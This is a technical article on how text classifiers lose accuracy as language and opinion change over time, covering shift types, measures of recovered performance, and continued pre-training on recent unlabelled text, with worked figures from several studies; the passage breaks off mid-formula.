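# Adapting a language model to a new time period without new human labels: methods and limits

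## What changes over time, and what remains to work with when no one labels the new text

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, which has learned general patterns from a very large body of text, and training it further on examples that people have labelled. The classifier then runs on text written later than those examples, when topics, vocabulary and opinions have changed, and it often makes more mistakes. Researchers call this time gap between a model's training data and the text it is used on temporal misalignment. The obvious remedy is to label recent text and train again, but often nobody does. Some methods instead try to recover the lost accuracy from unlabelled text and other material already available.

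In *Evolving Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Text Classification*, Chuang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to decide whether a tweet opposed COVID-19 vaccination, using tweets from December 2020 to May 2021. They started from BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by today's standards. The classifier reached a macro F1 score of 0.654 on tweets from the same months. (F1 combines the share of tweets in a class that the classifier finds with the share of its picks that are correct. Macro F1 averages this over the classes, and 1 is perfect.) Its average score over the next 13 months fell to 0.509. BERT was large enough to classify the later tweets better, since it scored 0.687 on them after training on labels from the whole period.

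Such mistakes need not cancel out. *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment* (Müller and Salathé, 2020) compares a classifier trained once, in August 2018, with one retrained every 90 days. Müller and Salathé converted the predictions into a weekly index from −1 (all tweets negative) to 1 (all positive). With a simple word-based model, the old classifier's index was 0.3 points higher than the updated one's by October 2020 and had missed a decline that began in mid-2019. The error with BERT was similar but smaller. Müller and Salathé rate their BERT models as mediocre, so the true size of the decline is uncertain. Still, a health agency relying on the old classifier would have seen steady support for vaccines while that support was probably falling.

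In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found similar results when they trained separate small language models on single years of web text and tested each one on the other years. The models predicted text from nearby years best, and their predictions worsened faster when the test text came after the training year than when it came before. The researchers also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, a far larger model, on material from different years. Scores fell over time on a task about scientific citations but rose on questions about the news. Later text is therefore not always harder, and a developer cannot tell how much performance will drop from the text's date alone.

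### Where labels enter the pipeline

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, describe the usual way of building such a system. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model predicts hidden or upcoming words in a huge collection of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) after each error. This needs no annotators, because the right answers are already in the text. Developers may then add continued pre-training, the same word-prediction exercise on a narrower collection closer to the intended use, such as recent tweets about vaccines. The last stage is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict labels from labeled texts.

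Fine-tuning needs gold labels, which are labels that developers treat as correct. People may write them, or developers may take them from reliable metadata. Luu and colleagues, for example, used the star ratings that Yelp reviewers had given and the names of the news outlets that had published articles. Gold labels are not fully reliable. When an expert relabelled 300 of the vaccine tweets, the expert's labels matched the annotators' majority label on 89.7% of them. A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, which developers then use for training as if it were correct. Pseudo-labels cost almost nothing, but they add the model's errors to the training data.

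As time passes, the pre-trained model may lack recent vocabulary, and the labelled examples may reflect an outdated relation between texts and labels. Luu and colleagues call these problems language shift and task shift, and consider them too closely linked to measure separately. The effect of time also depends on how much of the model developers fine-tune. *Drift Happens*, a 2026 comparison of neural networks on images, product reviews and scientific papers, examined frozen pre-trained encoders, whose weights stay fixed while a small added component learns the task. It found that they started with somewhat lower accuracy and then degraded more steadily.

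### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Statisticians describe the changes more exactly. Let *x* stand for a text and *y* for its label. P(x) is how often each text occurs, and P(y) is the share of each label. P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the text, and P(x|y) is the mix of texts within one class. The probability of meeting a text and a label together factors in two ways:

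P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given text does not, so P(y|x) stays the same. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tweet complaining that vaccine passes restrict freedom of movement. A classifier trained on the earliest part of the collection got it wrong, while one trained on a random sample from the whole period got it right. Passes were introduced only in May 2021, and Mu and colleagues think the first classifier probably failed because the topic was new. An annotator in 2020 would have chosen the same label once the term was explained.

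Under label shift, the proportions of the classes, P(y), change, but the distribution of text within each class, P(x|y), does not. In the data of Chuang and colleagues, anti-vaccination tweets made up 14% of tweets in the source period (the earlier, labeled period) and 57% in the final months of the target period (the later period, for which the method has no labels). If only the proportions had changed, any anti-vaccination tweet from 2022 could have been written in 2020.

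A change in the share of each label can harm a classifier. An ambiguous kind of tweet, such as "second shot today, feel awful", might make up 2% of the tweets against vaccination and 1% of the rest. If 14% of 10,000 tweets are against, 28 of those and 86 of the others take this form, so such a tweet has about a 25% chance of being against. If the share against rises to 57%, the counts become 114 and 43, and the chance rises to 73%. The best guess for such a tweet is now "against", although neither group has changed how it writes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) records in its table of shift types that label shift usually also changes P(y|x), the probability of a label given the text. The exception is text whose wording alone determines the label.

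In concept shift, the right label for the same text changes. P(y|x) changes even if P(x) and the class proportions stay the same. Opponents of vaccination caused such shifts on purpose. *How anti-vaccine groups are camouflaging themselves on Facebook*, in The Week, relayed an NBC News report that members of such groups wrote "danced" or "drank beer" for "got the vaccine". Hearing (2022) reported in *Fortune* that several groups had replaced the word "vaccine" with a carrot emoji. A post about a bad night of dancing thus took on a new meaning with the same wording. The people who define the categories can also cause concept shift. The guidelines of Chuang and colleagues count opposition to vaccination policies as "against". If a later team had decided to count only opposition to the vaccines themselves, it would have had to recheck every tweet attacking a mandate.

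Concept shift is the hardest of these to handle without new labels, because in the extreme case the new texts look just like the old ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, says that little is likely to work better than collecting new labels and starting over when the change is this drastic, but that most real changes are gradual.

Real drift mixes the three kinds of change. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" only for the case in which P(y|x) stays the same, and a looser term for everything else. The drift in the vaccine debate was far from pure. The share of hostile tweets quadrupled while new virus variants and vaccine brands brought new vocabulary, and code words spread on other platforms. Müller and Salathé say that in practice it is usually very difficult, if not impossible, to separate a change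 in meaning from a change in the mix of texts.

Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, checked 6,827 later clinical notes for three warning signs: low confidence in the model's predictions, an unusual position in its internal representation of the text, and rare medical terms. Low confidence flagged 28% of the notes, and they set the other two signs to flag the top 10% each. Only 0.13% of the notes showed all three. The signs do not correspond one to one to the three kinds of shift, but they overlap so little that a developer who monitors only one will miss much of what has changed.

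### Why nobody labels the new text

New text usually goes unlabeled because labeling costs too much. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in their survey *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, describe annotation as slow, costly manual work that does not easily scale to new uses. For the vaccine tweets, eight student volunteers took nine months to go through 9,373 tweets, nearly half of which were irrelevant.

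In *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021), Meta said that collecting enough labelled examples of a new kind of harmful post takes several months. People who want to get around a filter move faster than that. One Facebook group of 250,000 members told people to use code words for everything, according to Hearing. To keep up, Li, Xiao and colleagues, in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (2025), aimed to enforce advertising rules against new kinds of violation within days by giving a language model relevant examples to consult instead of waiting to retrain a classifier. When labels do arrive, they describe past data. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) builds this delay into its method, treating a change in the incoming data as an early warning to be confirmed once the labels arrive.

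Privacy limits the options further. Liu and colleagues used a commercial language model to suggest synonyms for legal and scientific terms, but privacy rules kept them from sending it clinical notes, so for those they used a published medical thesaurus. To protect patients, the people who prepared the hospital data had also replaced each note's exact date with a three-year interval.

### What remains

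Ramponi and Plank use the name unsupervised domain adaptation for learning from labelled data of one kind and unlabelled data of another. Most of that research concerns differences of genre or topic. Their survey concentrates on covariate shift, on the grounds that it assumes no labels from the target, and methods built with covariate shift in mind may fit poorly when opinion itself is moving. A developer facing a new period usually has some or all of the following:

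- **Old gold labels.** Nearly every method still fine-tunes on these, and some search them for examples that resemble the new text.
- **Old text.** Set beside new text, it allows developers to match the two periods, either by training a model to ignore the differences or by giving more weight to old examples that look recent.
- **New unlabelled text.** Continued pre-training uses it to teach the model current language. In self-labelling, a model fine-tuned on old labels assigns pseudo-labels to the new text once, and a new model trains on them.
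- **Dates.** Repeated self-training uses them to advance one period at a time, with each model labelling the text for its successor. Arithmetic on weights uses them to find how a model's weights differ between periods, and adds that difference to a classifier.
- **A newer pre-trained model.** Developers can fine-tune it on the old labels or have it label the new text.
- **Documents that state new facts.** Further training on them aims to replace outdated answers. The need is real in medicine: *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites a test of eight large models that often gave superseded verdicts on medical questions, because older literature dominated their training data.

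### Measuring how much a method recovers

Two reference points make these methods comparable. The source-only model is a model fine-tuned on source-period gold labels and used on later text unchanged. It is the floor. Gold retraining means fine-tuning on gold labels from the target period, either alone or together with the old ones, and it sets the standard. The gap closed is the share of the distance between them that a method covers:

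gap closed = (method − source-only) / (gold retraining − source-only)

Suppose the source-only model scores 60, an adapted model 66 and gold retraining 72. The method has gained 6 of a possible 12 points, or half the gap. A method that scores below the source-only model gets a negative figure. Chuang and colleagues use the same formula under the name "relative gain", with a model trained on both old and new labels as the standard.

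Liu and colleagues' results illustrate the measure on real data. Their method flags new documents that seem to have drifted and retrieves the three most similar old documents for each. It replaces terms in those old documents with synonyms to bring their wording closer to the new text. It then trains on the edited documents with their original gold labels. Gold retraining here uses only labels from the target period. The scores are micro F1, which pools all labelling decisions, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

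| Text | Source-only | Adapted | Gold retraining | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 52.9 | 64.0 | 76.7 | 47% |
| EU legal documents | 64.5 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 43% |
| Computer science abstracts | 45.9 | 61.6 | 72.2 | 60% |

Closing about half the gap is a good result for a method that needs no new labels, but the adapted models are still 11 to 13 points short. The percentage also depends on the metric. With macro F1, which weights rare and common categories equally, the figure for the abstracts drops from 60% to 49%.

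The share of the gap that a method recovers is an unreliable measure when the gap is small. Luu and colleagues found that a five-year gap between training and test data lowered scores by as much as 40 points when a model had to infer a politician's party from tweets, but by only about 1 point when it had to predict Yelp ratings. On the Yelp task, random variation of half a point would look like recovering half the gap.

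## How much fresh labels gain, and how the gain is measured

An old classifier can score worse on new text because the text is harder for any classifier or because the old labels are out of date. New labels would help little in the first case, but in the second, a classifier trained on them would do better on the same text. An old classifier's score can also hold steady even though a newly trained one would do far better. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2022) therefore ask separately whether a fixed model gets worse over time (temporal deterioration) and whether newer labels would improve results on a given period (temporal domain adaptation). The gain from newer labels is the one to measure here, because methods that work without new labels try to recover it.

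### The grid of training and test periods

To answer both questions, a researcher divides labelled data into periods, trains one model on each, and tests every model on every later period. Agarwal and Nenkova did this with tweets from 2014 to 2019. The task was named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The model was RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. These are its F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, rounded to one decimal place:

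| Test year | 2014 labels | 2015 labels | 2016 labels | 2017 labels | 2018 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67.5 | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 69.4 | 72.0 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | – | – |
| 2018 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 | – |
| 2019 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

Each column of the table gives one model's scores on tweets from different years, so it mixes the model's age with the difficulty of each year's tweets. The model trained on 2014 labels scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019, although its weights had not changed. Each row compares different models on the same tweets, which holds difficulty constant. On the 2019 tweets, the model trained on 2018 labels scored 2.2 points higher than the one trained on 2014 labels.

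Agarwal and Nenkova summarize the grid with two averages. Let M(i, j) be the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j, where period 1 is the oldest.

deterioration score = average of M(i, j) − M(i, i+1), over all j later than i+1

adaptation score = average of M(i, j) − M(1, j), over all i later than 1 and all j later than i

The deterioration score compares each model's later results with its first one, so a negative score means that models got worse with age. The adaptation score compares each model with the oldest model on the same test set, so a positive score means that newer labels helped. With six periods, each score averages ten differences. (Agarwal and Nenkova also give versions that compare only neighbouring periods, but consider these less stable.)

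In the grid above, the 2016 row adds one difference to the adaptation score, 72.0 − 69.4 = 2.6. The 2019 row adds four: 0.5, 1.1, 0.5 and 2.2. All ten differences add up to 13.9, so the adaptation score, their average, is about 1.4 points. The deterioration score is +3.2, which would suggest that RoBERTa improves with age. But that result depends entirely on the 2019 tweets, on which every model scored about ten points higher than on the 2018 tweets. Without the 2019 row, the deterioration score drops to −0.5, while the adaptation score rises only from 1.4 to 1.6.

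The tweet collection has only 2,000 tweets per year, too few to set some aside for testing within the training year, so the deterioration score does not count any drop between the training year and the next. The adaptation score likely understates the full gap between a source-only model and one retrained on gold labels from the target period, because the newest labels in each row are a year older than the test tweets, and the average includes models trained on labels only slightly newer than the oldest.

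### What newer labels gained on four tasks

Agarwal and Nenkova repeated the experiment on three other tasks, dividing 18 years of text into six periods of three years each:

- **Capitalisation.** The model restores capital letters in sentences from the *New York Times*, 1987 to 2004.
- **Sentiment.** The model decides whether an Amazon review from 2001 to 2018 gave more than three stars.
- **News section.** The model reads the first 50 words of a *New York Times* article from 1987 to 2004 and picks one of eight sections, such as sports or business.

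Only the tweets needed human annotators, since the other labels came from the text itself or its metadata. Within each task, every period had the same number of training examples, and each result averages three training runs. For comparison, Agarwal and Nenkova also trained an older type of neural network, one version with GloVe (a 2014 set of fixed numerical representations of words) and another without pre-training. Gold retraining always used only the newer labels.

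| Task | RoBERTa: deterioration | RoBERTa: adaptation | GloVe: deterioration | GloVe: adaptation | No pre-training: deterioration | No pre-training: adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | +3.2 | 1.4 | −1.3 | 4.1 | −6.6 | 6.4 |
| Capitalisation | −1.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Sentiment | +2.5 | 2.5 | +0.8 | 10.3 | −0.2 | 9.0 |
| News section | −3.7 | 5.8 | −2.7 | 7.9 | −5.7 | 16.7 |

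Newer labels helped RoBERTa on all four tasks, and all four gains were statistically significant. Its only significant deterioration was on news sections. (The significance test treats the ten differences as separate observations although they share many of the same scores, so it probably overstates the certainty.)

A model trained on old labels can hold or improve its score on newer text and still do worse than one trained on more recent labels. In the sentiment results, RoBERTa trained on reviews from 2001–2003 scored 69.9 on reviews from the next three years and 73.9 on those from 2016–2018. But RoBERTa trained on reviews from 2013–2015 scored 78.9 on the same 2016–2018 reviews, five points higher. A developer who tracked only the older model would see its score improve and miss this gap. On news sections, the oldest model fell from 84.2 to 78.2 between the first and last test periods,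 while the newest reached 86.6.

Whether a model seems to deteriorate also depends on the baseline, the score that later scores are compared with. *Drift Happens* uses each model's score on held-out text from the last period it trained on. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, it found that the error in predicted star ratings grew on later reviews, even for the most stable model. Agarwal and Nenkova, who take their baseline from one period later, found improvement on reviews from 2001 to 2018. The two studies also differ in years and error measures, so the choice of baseline may explain only part of the disagreement.

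The adaptation score also depends on the metric. The sentiment scores above are F1 for negative reviews only. Positive reviews make up about 80% of the data and are easy to recognise in any period, so averaging F1 over both classes cuts RoBERTa's adaptation score from 2.5 to 1.4.

Pre-training considerably reduced the need for new labels. On news sections, newer labels added 16.7 points to the score of a model without pre-training, but 5.8 to RoBERTa's. Larger models also often benefited less from new labels. On the same task, a smaller version of RoBERTa, with 82 million parameters (adjustable weights) instead of 125 million, gained 7.8 points. The gain did not fall steadily with size on named entities, where three sizes of RoBERTa gained 1.9, 0.3 and 1.4 points, from smallest to largest. A much larger model might need new labels even less, but the largest in these experiments had only 355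 million parameters.

### The rate of loss over eight tasks

Luu and colleagues built the comparison on identical text into their measure from the start. Their reference for each test period is a model trained on labels from that same period. If S(t′→t) is the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t, they compute

D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

The last factor is −1 if the training data is older than the test data and +1 if it is newer. A loss therefore counts as negative for older training data and positive for newer, and the values of D rise along the timeline. The temporal degradation score is the slope of the best-fit line through these values, averaged over all test periods.

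Suppose models trained on data from 2015, 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019 score 70, 76, 80, 77 and 72 on text from 2017. Then D is −10, −4, 0, 3 and 8, and the line rises by 4.3 points per year. This score measures how much a model loses on a given text because its labels come from another time. Despite its name, it does not track a fixed model as it ages. It also includes models trained on text newer than the test text, which rarely matters for a deployed classifier.

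Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on equally sized training sets from each period, with five runs per setting. The score was highest, at 7.72 points, for inferring a politician's party from a tweet. It was 5.46 for naming the publisher of a news article, 1.38 for summarising news, 0.98 for identifying how an article frames its subject, 0.96 for sorting names in tweets into people, places and organisations, and 0.26 for predicting Yelp ratings. These figures allow only a rough ranking because the paper gives the unit of time as a period in one place and a year in another, and its periods range from one year of tweets to two decades of scientific abstracts.

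The scores for the first and last periods are easier to interpret. They are macro F1 scores, except for news summaries, which are scored with Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Task | Old labels, old text | Old labels, new text | New labels, new text | Gain from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 94.1 | 52.4 | 88.2 | 35.8 |
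| Party of a politician | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 29.6 |
| Type of a scientific term | 67.9 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 15.3 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 79.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Framing of a news article | 27.0 | 26.0 | 33.4 | 7.4 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 74.3 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 5.7 |
| News summary | 36.4 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 2.8 |
| Yelp rating | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |

The old party classifier lost 43 points between 2015 and 2020, falling to about chance level. New labels recovered 29.6 of those points. Even a model trained on 2020 tweets did not recover the other 13.4, so an adaptation method should not be faulted for missing them. On article framing, the old model lost only one point, but new labels would have gained more than seven.

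Label shift (a change in the proportions of the classes) explains some but not all of these gaps. Republican politicians' tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. But the publisher task had the largest gap even though Luu and colleagues sampled its articles so that all three publishers were equally common in every period. The kind of text does not determine the result either, since inferring parties and sorting names both used tweets but had different results.

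### Errors that distort the comparison

Results from a single test year can mislead even when every model is tested on the same text. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names than earlier ones. Agarwal and Nenkova warn that testing on such a year alone could overstate the value of newer labels. On their 2019 tweets, moving from 2014 labels to 2017 labels gained only 0.5 points, but moving from 2017 to 2018 gained another 1.7. Part of that second gain may come from training on longer tweets rather than on newer language. The average gain also varied by test year and was 2.6 points on tweets from 2016 but 0.9 on those from 2018. Agarwal and Nenkova also tested an adaptation method that needs no new labels. It looked effective on the 2019 tweets, but its results across all years were inconsistent.

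Another error is to take the development set from the test year, as some earlier studies did. Developers use this small labelled sample to choose settings and decide which saved version of a model to keep, but a developer with no labels from the test year could not create one this way. Agarwal and Nenkova found, in experiments they do not report in detail, that this can exaggerate the benefit of newer data. They instead set aside 20% of each training period. A development set from the target period would also bring new labels, unnoticed, into a method that supposedly uses none.

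When training sets differ in size, the effect of newer labels is mixed with the effect of more labels. In *Drift Happens*, each model trains on everything up to its cutoff date, so later models have both newer and more data. This is realistic for a company that retrains on its whole archive, but it cannot show how much recency alone helps. The same problem arises when gold retraining combines old and new labels and the source-only model has only the old ones. Part of the gap between them may then come from the extra examples, and a method that adds no examples will seem to recover too little of it.

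Pre-training data that already covers the test period is the hardest problem to avoid. RoBERTa's pre-training text runs to February 2019, so even the version fine-tuned on 2014 labels was pre-trained on text from most of the test years. A developer whose model must handle future text has no such advantage, so the real gap could be larger than the measured one. Agarwal and Nenkova looked for this effect using GloVe and ELMo, word representations pre-trained on text from before 2016. Both kept improving on Amazon reviews from 2016–2018, as they had on earlier reviews. That is reassuring for sentiment, but it is weak evidence about tasks that depend on new names and events.

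Thomas and colleagues removed the overlap by pre-training a separate model on each year's text. But they measured how well the models predicted words, not their performance on a labelled task.

### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, avoided the problem of unequal sizes when they studied shorter gaps on Twitter. They trained each model once on old labels only and once on a mixture of old labels and labels from the test period, with the same total number of examples. Averaged over ten models of up to 354 million parameters, the models without new labels did worse by:

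- 4.5 points on hate speech detection
- 2.4 points on named entity recognition
- 1.7 points on deciding whether a name refers to a given entity
- 0.8 points on topic classification
- −0.1 points on sentiment, which means that new labels did not help

The two researchers suggest that performance drops most on the first three tasks because they depend on names and events. The sizes of their data sets imply that new labels made up only about 17% of the mixture for sentiment and 46% for deciding what a name refers to, so training entirely on new labels might produce a larger gain. Models whose pre-training text covered the test period showed no consistent advantage.

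Their hate speech result also shows that events can matter more than elapsed time. The test tweets all came from the 11 days after the training data ended. Hateful tweets were more common in the training sets that included new labels, so Ushio and Camacho-Collados discarded training examples to equalise the proportions and repeated the comparison. The relative gain in accuracy fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. Label shift may account for part of that fall, but discarding examples could also have lowered the gain.

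*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) compares two versions of a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The performance of the version trained only once declined gradually over 52 weeks, while that of the version retrained every 13 weeks jumped back up after each retraining. Both versions were tested on the same questions each week, so the difference between them cannot come from some weeks being harder than others.

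The annual LongEval campaign, which began in 2023, invites research teams to test their systems on data collected after the training period. Its results mostly show how the performance of fixed systems changes over time. *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) reports an average web search score of 0.320 on searches from the same month as the training data, 0.326 a month later and 0.323 after three months, where 1 is a perfect ranking. *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 0.318 five months after the training data, but only 0.238 after seven months.

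That sudden drop is hard to attribute to ageing. Even the most stable system lost 17%, and systems with no neural component fell about as much as the others. The two test sets also contained different searches, 407 in the first and 1,518 in the second, so the later set may have been harder. No system was retrained on recent data, so the results don't show how much retraining would have recovered.

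LongEval's sentiment task raises a similar doubt. *Keeping in Time* (Ninalga, 2023) reports the smallest performance drop of any entrant on the short-term test, 6.6%. But when Ushio and Camacho-Collados used data from the same task, adding labels from the test period brought no improvement. New labels may therefore be unable to fix at least some of the drop on these tweets. Only four teams entered the sentiment task in each of 2023 and 2024, and the 2025 edition had only search tasks (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025, *LongEval at CLEF 2025*).

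Evidence on much larger models has the same limitation. Thomas and colleagues had no version of GPT-5.6 trained on newer labels to compare with the fixed versions. Their results still help predict a fixed model's next score. Across 19 open models and 12 data sets, predicting from the most recent year's score alone gave an average error about a third smaller than predicting from the average of all past years' scores.

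Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did retrain larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, divided into 12 consecutive batches. For each test batch, they trained one model on earlier requests only and another on an equal number of requests drawn from all batches up to and including the test batch. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged which one answered better. The model with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, and the rest were ties. (The paper's headline figure of 73% losses also includes comparisons between different groups of users and different places, where the losses were far larger.)

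Models trained on fresh data won about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, a modest advantage for a time gap of at most about a year. The advantage did not shrink with model size, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did no better with old data than the 7-billion version. OpenAI's models, not people, wrote the training answers, so the experiment measures the value of recent examples more than that of new human labels. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves, later requests tended to be longer and to specify the format of the answer. Some of the advantage may therefore come from learning how people had begun to phrase their requests.

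## Continued pre-training on recent unlabelled text

Continued pre-training updates the language model on raw text, the easiest data to collect from a new period, before fine-tuning it on the old labels. In tests since 2021, the updated language model has predicted recent text better. The fine-tuned classifier often improves too, but mostly because the model has seen more text from the task's domain, whatever its date.

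The method relies on old labels carrying over to new words. Suppose the labelled tweets include many complaints about "mandates", which annotators marked as opposing vaccination, and people began to write about "vaccine passes" only later. A model trained on enough recent tweets may come to represent the two terms similarly because they appear in similar sentences. Fine-tuning on the old complaints about mandates would then also train the classifier to label complaints about passes as opposing vaccination, even though no annotator has seen them.

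### The procedure

The developer first collects text from the target period, ideally from the same source as the text to be classified. The date a web page was copied may not be the date its text was written. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web at regular intervals. Only 30–40% of the addresses in each copy were new. The rest had been copied before, and their pages may not have changed since. The archive's coverage also varies. Thomas and colleagues note that it widened its search in 2017, which doubled the number of websites in one widely used training collection and tripled it in two others. A model trained on later copies adapts to these changes in coverage as well as to changes in language.

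Training then resumes with the model's original objective. Models such as BERT predict hidden words from the words on both sides, while models such as GPT-2 predict each word from those before it:

masked loss = −(1/|M|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | the text with all of M hidden), summed over every position i in M

next-word loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T

M is the set of hidden positions and T is the length of the text, both counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity, or pseudo-perplexity for masked models. Lower values are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as one that spreads its probability equally over eight options.

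Finally, the developer fine-tunes the updated model on gold labels from the source period, minimising −log p(y|x), where y is the label of text x. What the model has learned about recent text can help only if fine-tuning on old examples uses it.

### Separating the domain from the period

Continued pre-training changes two things at once. BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, so a million recent Reddit comments show it both how people write on Reddit and what they are currently writing about. Old comments would teach the first lesson just as well. Let S be the score on target-period text after fine-tuning on the same old labels. With equal amounts of extra text,

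domain gain = S(old extra text) − S(no extra text)

period gain = S(recent extra text) − S(old extra text)

A study that compares only recent text with no extra text cannot separate the gain from extra text from the gain from its being recent, and can easily credit both to recency. *TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) continued pre-training RoBERTa on 124 million tweets from 2018 to 2021. The model's average score on seven tweet classification tasks rose from 61.3 to 66.2. None of the test tweets was written after 2018, so up-to-date language cannot explain the improvement. The paper used these tasks only to check that its models worked, and measured ageing separately.

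### Thirty-six months of Reddit

Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, designed an experiment to separate the two gains. For each of the 36 months from March 2017 to February 2020, they collected a million unlabelled Reddit comments from two large news forums and 25,000 labelled comments from five political forums. They used 20,000 of the labelled comments for fine-tuning and 5,000 for testing. The label was the forum where a comment appeared, such as r/conservative or r/libertarian. Each forum contributed equal numbers of labelled comments every month, which rules out label shift and means that random guessing would score 20 in macro F1.

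They prepared BERT in three ways. The first version had no further pre-training. The second was pre-trained further on a million news comments spread evenly over all 36 months, which adapts it to the domain. For the third, they trained 36 models, each on a million comments from a single month, which adapts them to both the domain and the period. Each model took about three hours to train on one graphics processor.

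Training BERT on comments from mixed months cut its pseudo-perplexity on the political comments from 19.54 to 8.36. Training on comments from the same month as the test set cut it by a further 1.03% on average. The loss is the logarithm of pseudo-perplexity, so adapting to the domain lowered the loss by about 0.85 per token, while adapting to the month lowered it by about 0.01, some 80 times less. The benefit of matching the month was also short-lived. On comments from December 2019, the model adapted to April 2017 was 5.7% worse than the one trained on mixed months.

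Röttger and Pierrehumbert then fine-tuned the models, either on labels drawn from all months or on labels from the test month only. These are the average macro F1 scores over the 36 monthly test sets:

| Extra text | 2,000 labels, all months | 2,000 labels, test month | 20,000 labels, all months | 20,000 labels, test month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.95 | 37.59 | 43.21 | 45.41 |
| All months | 39.11 | 40.19 | 43.84 | 46.02 |
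| Test month | 39.01 | 40.38 | 43.81 | 46.12 |

With 20,000 labels from all months, BERT scored 43.81 when adapted to unlabelled text from the right month and 43.84 when adapted only to the domain. With labels from the right month, it scored between 45.41 and 46.12. Unlabelled text from the right month therefore produced none of the improvement that labels from that month did.

Domain adaptation did help, especially when labels were scarce. With 2,000 labels, it improved on the unadapted model by 3.2 points, twice as much as switching to labels from the test month. With 20,000 labels, it added only 0.6 points, while labels from the test month added 2.2.

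The comparison tests an easier problem than the one a developer usually faces, in which the training data is older than the text to be classified. The mixed text covered all 36 months, so about 28,000 of its million comments came from the test month, and the mixed labels included some from that month too. On comments from December 2019, an unadapted BERT fine-tuned only on labels from April 2017 scored about 11% lower than one fine-tuned on labels from December 2019. The experiment does not show whether pre-training on recent comments would have helped the classifier with the older labels.

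### Why better word prediction did not improve the classifier

To find out what the monthly models had learned, Röttger and Pierrehumbert traced the improvement in pseudo-perplexity to individual tokens. Proper nouns made up 4.8% of the hidden tokens but accounted for 37% of the improvement. Proper and common nouns together accounted for 67%.

The largest gains came from names in the news, including Rex Tillerson, whom Donald Trump dismissed as secretary of state in March 2018, and "2019-nCoV", an early name for the coronavirus. Such names appear in bursts. The last subword piece of "Kavanaugh", the name of a Supreme Court nominee, appeared in 107 of the 5,000 test comments from September 2018, but in no more than nine in any month after December 2018.

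These names were little help in telling the forums apart, because people discussed the same events in all of them. Of the word pieces behind the biggest gains, 66% appeared in more than one forum in the same month, and the most frequent ones appeared in all five. The other 34% each appeared in only one forum, but they occurred in at most 1,789 comments, or 1% of the test data, so even perfect use of them could hardly have changed the score.

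The forums did differ in how people wrote about an event. When Trump dismissed Tillerson, one user of r/politics expressed sympathy for him, while a user of r/the_donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, insulted him. The two news forums ban overtly partisan posts, so BERT had little chance to learn that difference from them.

The two objectives reward different knowledge, as a small calculation shows. Taken on its own, a word w changes the odds of class a over class b by the factor

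P(w|a) / P(w|b)

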